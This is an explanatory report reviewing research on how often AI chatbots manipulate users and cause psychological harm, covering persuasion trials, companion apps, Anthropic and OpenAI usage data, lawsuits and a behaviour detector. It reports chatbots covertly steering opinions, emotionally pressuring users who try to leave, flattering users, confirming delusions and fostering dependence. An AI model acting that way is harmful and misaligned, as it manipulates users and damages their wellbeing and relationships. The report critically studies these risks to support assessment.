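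Few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes, even though each claim can be inspected. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting information to get around someone's judgement as manipulation, so some of these conversations may qualify, but the size of the effect doesn't show how many. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A severity rating based on the first figure would greatly overstate the lasting change in opinion, although any votes cast in the meantime couldn't be undone.

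Covert influence is closer to manipulation than open persuasion is, but in the best field test so far it was much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation changed them by 21 points.

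One likely reason is that people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The study concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the strong effects found in the laboratory have not appeared in the real world. An assessor estimating likelihood therefore has to combine the effect of a conversation with how often such conversations happen. The assessor also needs figures for the specific model being assessed, because persuasiveness varies between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

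Researchers could partly separate manipulation from persuasion by telling some participants what the chatbot is trying to do. If the chatbot's effect depends on hiding its goal, the effect should be smaller for those participants. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion on all 60 UK policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. But disclosure can also make people distrust a good argument, so the reduction doesn't measure manipulation alone.

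### Emotional pressure when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to end a conversation. An AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot, and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

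In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, and the rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, never used emotional manipulation, so a companion app can work without it.

These rates are per goodbye. In three other sets of chatbot conversations the researchers examined, users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations. If the same is true of the five apps, between 4% and 9% of all their conversations include an attempt to manipulate the user into staying. The 5% rate assumed earlier for the imaginary companion app is therefore realistic.

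The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot then gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In another experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in chat | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
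|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They were curious when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, and the more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, even after the chatbot had role-played grabbing them.

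The most effective tactic caused no more backlash than a neutral goodbye, even though people rated it as more manipulative. A company that relied on complaints or cancellations would notice a chatbot that role-plays grabbing people's arms but miss the one that keeps them talking longest. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't need a long relationship.

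This is good evidence of process harm, but the measured outcome, about 80 extra seconds of chat, is trivial. The study can't show whether hundreds of such goodbyes make anyone dependent. The participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot they had just started using. A lonely user who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find "I exist solely for you" much harder to ignore.

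### Self-reports and behavioural tests of autonomy

Some psychologists measure autonomy by using questionnaires to ask people how far they feel that their actions are their own choice. These questionnaires are based on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and people's sense of self, notes that designers have also used the theory to judge whether a technology supports or undermines well-being. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't treat all delegation as harm. For example, someone who happily leaves their tax return to an accountant can report that they chose to do so freely.

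But people can feel free while someone else is steering them. After DeepMind's finance experiments, participants rated their agreement that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 out of 5 with both kinds of steering, although the model was pursuing a hidden goal in every conversation. A questionnaire about felt autonomy would probably have missed the steering too.

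Behavioural measures, such as how much people argue back, don't depend on people noticing that they are being manipulated. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI raised fewer objections and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. Objections are a useful sign that people are using their own judgement, though people may also stay quiet because they agree.

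Another measure is whether people follow bad advice. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers told an AI adviser to argue for a chosen answer, correct or not, and to lie if that helped. A participant who picks a wrong answer because the adviser recommended it has clearly deferred too much. This measure only works for questions with a known answer, so it can't be used for decisions such as whether to leave a partner or change careers.

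Researchers can also count how many decisions people delegate, or take the AI away and test what people can do alone. The study of programmers that CFG cites is close to the second kind, and it found that those who had AI write their code understood it less well. Surveys are weaker evidence of lost ability. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 670 people in which daily use of AI was associated with less independent thinking, but people who dislike thinking things through may use AI more. A test of unaided performance measures only competence, so someone could do well on it by writing an excellent essay alone, even if the opinions in the essay came from a chatbot.

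### Anthropic's analysis of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. AI models rated each relevant conversation on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect users' privacy, people saw only summaries of groups of conversations.

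In one typical group of conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. In another, it told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of software development conversations, which made up about 40% of use.

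The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

The severity levels and rates in these figures can't be used in a risk matrix as they are. "Severe" often describes how much a user delegates or how strongly the AI confirms a delusion, rather than how much damage results. Someone who lets Claude make many good decisions for them could be rated more severe than someone who sends a single message that ends a marriage. The rate is per conversation, and because the analysis looks at each conversation separately, it can't show whether 1,000 severe conversations come from 1,000 people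 or from 50.

The analysis also doesn't measure autonomy as a capacity. Sharma and colleagues deliberately judge what happens in a situation, not what a person remains able to do, and they count lost skills only if people need them to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

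### Why people rate disempowering conversations highly

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average.

Chatbots respond this way partly because users often ask them to. Users want to hear that they are right about an ex-partner, or they want a message they can send immediately. They also enjoy agreement. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred those chatbots.

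People also can't lower their ratings for a mistake they haven't noticed. Interactions in which users had adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings. Those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements got much lower ratings, probably because these signs often included regret. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which AI argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

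Some of the high ratings may be deserved. A parent who asks Claude to write a birthday message and likes the result hasn't necessarily lost anything. But this parent and someone whose delusion Claude has confirmed may both rate the reply highly, so a company can't use ratings to tell them apart. Training on such ratings could also make the problem worse. Anthropic tested one of the models it uses to score replies during training and found that its scores neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged disempowering answers.

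### What experiments can't test

Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm, so experiments test only mild manipulation. DeepMind's participants risked about a dollar on fictional funds and had to pass a quiz on the debriefing before they left. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the false beliefs their AI had encouraged. That is reassuring for the participants, but it also shows how different the experiment is from a delusion that goes unchallenged for months.

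An assessor can't simply scale up these mild effects. The experiments overstate the danger if people are more careful with their life savings than with a one-dollar bonus, but understate it if a frightened, isolated person resists less than a paid volunteer does.

Experiments of this size are also likely to miss rare harms. Researchers can use simulated users to test a model under harsher instructions. In DeepMind's simulated policy conversations, 64.5% of replies with explicit steering were manipulative, about twice the rate with real people. But a simulated user can't be harmed, so these tests measure only attempts at manipulation.

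Records of real conversations include serious cases, but they have no control group. Sharma and colleagues describe users who lost money or ended relationships after Claude confirmed their conspiracy theories, but nobody knows how many would have done so anyway.

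## How often do chatbots harm people psychologically, and whom?

Chatbots have probably caused some people severe psychological harm, but nobody has measured how often. To rate likelihood, an assessor needs to know what share of users came to harm in a given period, excluding those who would have come to harm anyway. Randomized trials are the best way to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot, but they are too small to catch rare harms. Company data cover hundreds of millions of users but show only signs of distress, not what caused it. Lawsuits and news stories describe severe harm in detail but don't show how many people used the same chatbot safely.

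### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text chat, a professional-sounding voice, or a warmer, more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned personal topics (such as what the person was grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology) or a free choice. This produced nine groups of about 109 people.

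The table shows how final scores differed between voice and text, after adjusting for starting scores, age, gender and daily use. The last column shows the difference in final scores associated with one standard deviation more daily use, a typical gap between participants.

| Outcome (range of scale) | Professional voice | Warm voice | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
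| Contact with other people (0–5) | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

All of these differences are small. Fang and colleagues report that both voices significantly reduced loneliness, dependence and problematic use, but this result may come from a statistical mistake. The figures printed with the analysis imply about 4,900 independent observations, five times the number of participants. If the analysis counted each person five times, its margins of error are less than half as wide as they should be, and most of the differences between voice and text could be due to chance. Another analysis in the paper's appendix, which allows for repeated measurements of the same person, found no significant effect of any assigned voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did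 When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* also reports that voice mode made no difference.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT was harmless, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers couldn't rule out causes such as holidays or the season. Participants also used ChatGPT very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

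Many people also dropped out of the trial. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. If people whom the chatbot upset were more likely to leave, the chatbot would look safer in the trial than it is. Many others may have left because they tired of a daily task.

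### Why the link with heavy use may not be causal

People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. Unlike most of the voice effects, this link would remain after correcting for counting each person five times. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so those who talked more may have been different from the start.

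Phang and colleagues found that people who had less contact with others before the trial used ChatGPT slightly more during it (correlation −0.09). Loneliness may therefore lead to heavy use as well as result from it. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for differences that existed on the first day, but not for events during the month. If a participant's girlfriend left him in the second week, he might see fewer people, feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. The data would link his heavy use to his loneliness even if ChatGPT had no effect on him or helped a little.

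The link is also fairly weak. Time spent with ChatGPT had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in a person's social contact, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. OpenAI says the correlations are not causal and advises against generalizing from the results. Researchers could test for a causal effect by randomly assigning some participants a daily time limit on chatbot use.

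Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users by running automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveying 4,076 people. They looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Most of the emotional cues they searched for, such as seeking support or expressing affection, each appeared in fewer than 1% of the typical heavy user's conversations. But the tenth of users who showed a cue most often showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, most people's emotional use stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose.

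If harm follows the same pattern, an average for all users would be misleading, as it was for the hypothetical companion app whose cases all came from its heaviest users. But talking to a chatbot about feelings isn't in itself a harm, and the researchers didn't know what else was happening in these people's lives.

### Larger and longer studies

A larger trial found more attachment but almost no change in mental health. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of an open AI model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal workings. The warm versions joked, showed simulated emotion and claimed to have had their own experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each person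 one version and either emotional or political topics.

The warm chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health (anxiety, depression and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection) compared with the cold versions. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. If the warm chatbots had made one person in 20 worse by a full standard deviation, the average would have moved by about 0.05. The trial is good evidence that a month of light use doesn't seriously harm large numbers of typical adults, unless it also helped others enough to offset the harm in the average.

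People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study, who talked to the chatbot only once in the month. The politics group had better emotional health than these people, and the emotional group had about the same. Emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

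The warm versions made people more attached than the cold versions did. Participants were 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations with the warm versions ended. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical AI model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

Kirk and colleagues also counted people who grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which they regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, the figure was one in 11.

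These figures are poor estimates of the likelihood of harm because the pattern is a weak sign of it. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether their sadness and their liking rose or fell. The pattern appeared in 23% of participants, and about a quarter would have fallen into each group if both measures had moved at random. Much of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence, but it shows only that attachment changed, not that anyone's life got worse.

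Other studies have found benefits. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness chatbot had better well-being than those who didn't. But in another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have helped them.

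Four to six weeks is a short time for dependence to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. But people who are already unhappy may be more likely to keep talking to a companion, so this link, like the one with heavy use, doesn't establish cause.

Even the largest of these trials couldn't measure the rate of a rare, severe harm. If none of 2,028 people in a trial became severely ill within a month, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700, by the usual statistical rule.

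### What OpenAI's figures count

ChatGPT is the largest source of data on rare problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of three kinds of trouble. The company defined each kind, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and searched for matching conversations. The definition of emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, well-being or obligations.

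OpenAI published the estimates on October 27, 2025. Raicu writes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The table uses that figure to convert the shares into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
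| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The message figure for suicide includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) but gave no new percentages. If the share of users with heightened attachment had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people would have been affected. But OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT responds to such users, so the share may have changed.

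We can't tell from a weekly figure how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed heightened attachment every week, and 7.8% (52 times 0.15%) if they were different people each week. The yearly share is probably much closer to 0.15%, since attachments tend to last, but OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to check.

The estimates also depend on how well the company detects these signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 0.1% of all users as too attached, two thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system would also miss anyone who hides their distress from the chatbot. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

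Even perfect detection wouldn't show what caused the distress. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some of its users will have them in any given week. To find out whether ChatGPT makes these symptoms more common, researchers would need to know how common they are among similar people who don't use it. Only users can become attached to ChatGPT, but an assessor would still need to know how the attached users would have fared without it.

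Anthropic's figures for Claude are not comparable, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of users. At their rates, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

### Flattering advice and other people

Some harm falls on people who never use the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested advice from sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Participants who got such advice about a conflict with another person were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those advised by a less flattering chatbot. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

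Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. User ratings would therefore miss this harm too, and the company's data is unlikely to include harm to people other than the user, such as a sister who never gets an apology.

This is stronger evidence of causation than the link with heavy use, but the outcomes are mild and uncertain. Participants reported what they intended to do rather than what they did, and someone who decides not to apologize may be right. Wanting to use a chatbot again is also much less serious than depending on it. Many people ask chatbots about their relationships, so even a small effect could prolong many quarrels, though nobody has counted how many.

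### Cases, lawsuits and forum posts

The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports on users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged.

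In its February 2026 update, OpenAI said that a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers planned to file more. A complaint gives only one side, and OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement until the facts come out. But a court can obtain chat logs and medical records, so a trial may provide better evidence about the cause of one death than any survey could. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of victims, because it also depends on publicity and on whether a family finds the conversations and wants to sue.

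Clinical case reports can add a diagnosis, a medical history and a timeline, which help show whether an illness began before the chatbot use. Health-record studies search the notes of thousands of patients for mentions of chatbots. The total number of patients is known, but these studies count only people who reached a clinic and whose clinician wrote down the chatbot use. Clinicians also can't record what a patient tells only a chatbot, as Rottenberg did with ChatGPT.

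*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users* (Dupré, 2026) describes a review of published evidence in JMIR Mental Health that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms and self-harm. It also mentions short-term reductions in loneliness as a possible benefit. Such a review can show which harms to look for, but it can't provide a rate from studies that didn't measure one.

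Forum posts have the same limitation. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from Reddit's r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Difficulty with self-control, including addiction and relapse, was the largest group of themes, at about 39% of the posts they sorted. But such forums attract people who already think they have a problem, so their posts are a poor basis for estimating how common addiction is among chatbot users.

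None of these sources includes the number of people who used the chatbot in the same way, which is needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. Fifty deaths among 100,000 users would be one in 2,000, a catastrophic rate for any product. If there were 900 million users, the same fifty deaths would still be terrible for the families, but the rate would be one in 18 million.

They also lack a comparison group. If ten in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, that is 90,000 deaths among 900 million people. Many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT in their last weeks even if it had no effect on them. ChatGPT could have raised the total, lowered it or left it unchanged. The details of a case can still be strong evidence about that person, for example if a chatbot encouraged a suicide or helped to plan it. Zhu and colleagues cite the case of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old who reportedly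 received dangerous instructions from a chatbot before his death. Such cases make it reasonable to conclude that severe harm sometimes occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### Who seems most at risk

One group can suffer more harm than another because its members use chatbots more, or because the same amount of use hurts them more. Most of the evidence is about differences in use. Lonely people had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and less sociable people used it for slightly longer. It is much less certain that an hour with a chatbot does more harm to a lonely person than to someone else, and a lonely person may also have more to gain.

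Fang and colleagues found that people who had already used companion chatbots ended the trial more dependent on ChatGPT, and that people with a strong tendency to become attached to others ended it lonelier. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender were also lonelier and more dependent. Because the researchers assigned voices at random, this last result is the least likely to reflect earlier differences between people. But they tested many characteristics and used the same type of analysis, which may have counted people several times, so all three results need confirmation.

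The evidence on age is mixed. In a survey by Kirk and colleagues, a third of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and younger adults were more likely to have. But in one of Fang and colleagues' analyses, older participants became slightly more dependent.

Teenagers are a particular worry because several of the best-known deaths involved them, but neither of the two large trials included teenagers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the chatbot failed in five key areas when the campaign group Common Sense Media tested it. This is evidence of a hazard, since the group tested the product and did not study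 its effects on teenagers who used it.

People with suicidal thoughts or a history of psychosis are probably at the highest risk of severe harm. The evidence for this is individual stories and the clinical reasoning that a chatbot can do more damage by agreeing with a delusion than by agreeing with an everyday plan. At Sharma and colleagues' rates, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 300,000 a day with severely vulnerable users. That is about four times the number with severe potential to distort beliefs, so most conversations with these users don't carry that danger.

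Protecting only these groups would be a mistake. The study of sycophantic advice found effects across a broad range of people and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. An assessor has little reason to assume that ordinary users are safe, at least from mild social harm.

### The range the evidence allows

Among adults who talk to a warm chatbot about their feelings most days for a month, an estimated zero to one in ten suffer mild harm, such as an attachment that bothers them but leaves the rest of their life intact. The low end is possible because Kirk and colleagues found almost no change in average mental health. The high end counts everyone in their one-in-11 estimate as harmed. For young adults who use chatbots weekly, the high end would rise to about one in four if the assessor accepted self-reports of dependence, since 74 of the 290 people Milton and colleagues surveyed said they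 were dependent.

The range for severe harm is far wider. If ChatGPT severely harmed everyone OpenAI flagged for heightened attachment, and the same people were flagged every week, the yearly likelihood would be about one in 670 users. If it severely harmed only 90 of its 900 million users a year, an invented number meant to represent a few well-documented cases, the likelihood would be one in 10 million.

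The high figure is about 15,000 times the low one, and neither is a strict limit, since OpenAI could be missing cases and the true number of victims is unknown. On a matrix with tenfold likelihood bands, severe harm could belong in any of about five neighbouring rows. The imaginary companion app's assumed rate of one severe case per 1,000 users a year is near the top of this range. That rate could be too low for an app that attracts lonely people and encourages them to stay, and is probably too high for a chatbot used mostly for work.

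## Can a chatbot's behaviour be monitored as a substitute for measuring harm?

A company can't see whether a user has lost sleep or stopped calling friends, but it has a record of everything its chatbot wrote. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes monitoring the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's condition. Such monitoring can show how often a chatbot exposes people to a hazard, but not yet how often they come to harm, because nobody has linked the detected behaviours to what later happens to users.

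### Eight behaviours to watch for

The Microsoft researchers call these behaviours risk factors, meaning observable things a chatbot does that may raise the chance of harm but are not harm themselves. Doctors measure cholesterol for a similar reason, but they relied on it only after long studies had linked it to heart disease. The researchers chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, are narrowly defined, and show signs that a detector can find in a single reply.

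| Behaviour | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | "I want to keep existing" | Summarizing a debate about machine consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | Recalling a childhood or a sister | Telling a story clearly meant as an illustration |
| Claiming a physical body | Saying it is sitting next to the user | Saying it searched the web |
| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
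| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because it would be lonely | Offering to continue later |
| Encouraging the user to replace people | Saying the user is better off talking to it than to friends | Saying it can complement other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | "I will always back you up" | Supporting one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Explaining how to track a partner secretly | Discussing privacy risks in general |

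Some dangerous replies fit none of these definitions. A chatbot that tells a frightened user that people are spying on them endorses a delusion, but it doesn't promise to agree in future. The "one more thing" reply to a goodbye, which kept people chatting longest in the experiments on companion apps, doesn't count as reinforcing attachment, because the chatbot doesn't appeal to its own needs. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they chose behaviours partly for ease of measurement. A low count of the listed behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

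### How the detector works

The researchers had few labelled examples of these behaviours, so they generated their own. For each behaviour, they used software to write 700 single messages and 300 longer conversations that might provoke it, then sent them to several AI models. This produced 47,062 usable replies. An AI judge checked the replies for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each, and the majority vote set the label. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 resulting labels were positive. One human annotator checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them, but a single annotator can't show how often two people would agree.

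The detector has two stages. First, a simple statistical model estimates how likely a reply is to show each behaviour. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the real cases in their development data, so it also lets through many false alarms. An AI judge then checks only the cases that pass, and the detector flags a behaviour if the judge confirms it. This cut the judge's work by 73% on the test data and by 97.1% on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with older GPT models. The reduction is useful to a company that has to scan millions of replies a day.

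On replies that the human annotator had labelled, the detector's precision averaged 0.86 over the eight behaviours, meaning that 86% of its flags were correct. Its average recall was 0.76, so it found 76% of the cases. Its average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.79. An AI judge that checked everything had an F1 score of 0.77, but the difference could easily be due to chance because the test set had only about 190 replies. Every version of the detector did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58. This is a serious weakness because claims of emotion are among the behaviours it flags most often.

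The detector performed somewhat worse on real companion chats. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 2,123 conversations with the companion app Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Akpinar and colleagues checked 100 of the detector's flags on these chats and estimated its precision at 76%. They couldn't estimate recall, because nobody had labelled the replies that the detector hadn't flagged.

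The rate of these behaviours in ordinary use is also unclear. In a sample of 10,066 WildChat replies, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% and the AI judge alone flagged 0.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the two-stage detector is supposed to flag a behaviour only if the judge does too. A company that used either figure as the likelihood of a behaviour could be wrong by a factor of almost four, before considering harm.

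### Why replies are not independent events

The detections cluster, both within a single reply and across consecutive replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm connected with their chatbot use. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detector on 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in this collection. Once the detector had flagged a behaviour, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to flag the same behaviour in the next reply, with the lowest figure for claims of emotion and the highest for reinforcing attachment. Different behaviours also appeared together in one reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as chance would predict. Akpinar and colleagues left out privacy violations, which were too rare to analyze.

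Suppose the imaginary companion app reinforces attachment in 2% of its replies. If replies were independent, the chance of three given consecutive replies all doing so would be 8 in a million. If each such reply makes the next reply 7.3 times as likely as usual to do the same, the chance is about 426 in a million. An assessor who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of such a run by a factor of more than 50.

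A likelihood per reply, like a likelihood per conversation, doesn't show who is affected. A rate of 2% could mean that every user gets an occasional clingy message, or that one user in 50 gets only clingy messages. Counting the users who get repeated flags would distinguish these cases. Because replies are clustered by user, 6,237 replies also contain less information than 6,237 independent observations would, so margins of error calculated per reply are too narrow.

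The clusters alone don't show that one claim of emotion leads to another. Suppose one conversation in ten is with a character who claims emotions in half of its replies, and the other nine contain no such claims. Overall, 5% of replies claim emotions, but after one claim the chance of another is 50%, even if no reply affects any other.

An experiment with simulated users gives better evidence that one reply influences later ones. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which a chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale of concern than in the unchanged conversation, with no clear sign that the effect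 was fading. One bad reply therefore seems to make later ones modestly worse.

The exact multiples may not apply to other users. Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed by chatbot use and selected parts of their conversations that showed harmful behaviour. Detections in ordinary conversations could cluster more or less strongly.

### What would link the behaviours to harm

Akpinar and colleagues say that their patterns describe the chatbot's behaviour, and that only a separate study over time could show which patterns predict harm to users. Such a study could recruit several thousand users of companion apps who agree to have their chats scanned. Researchers would measure the users' loneliness, sleep, social contact and dependence at the start and every few months afterwards. Clinicians who hadn't seen the detector's results would interview some of the users. The detections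 would predict harm if users who received long runs of flagged replies later got worse more often than similar users who didn't.

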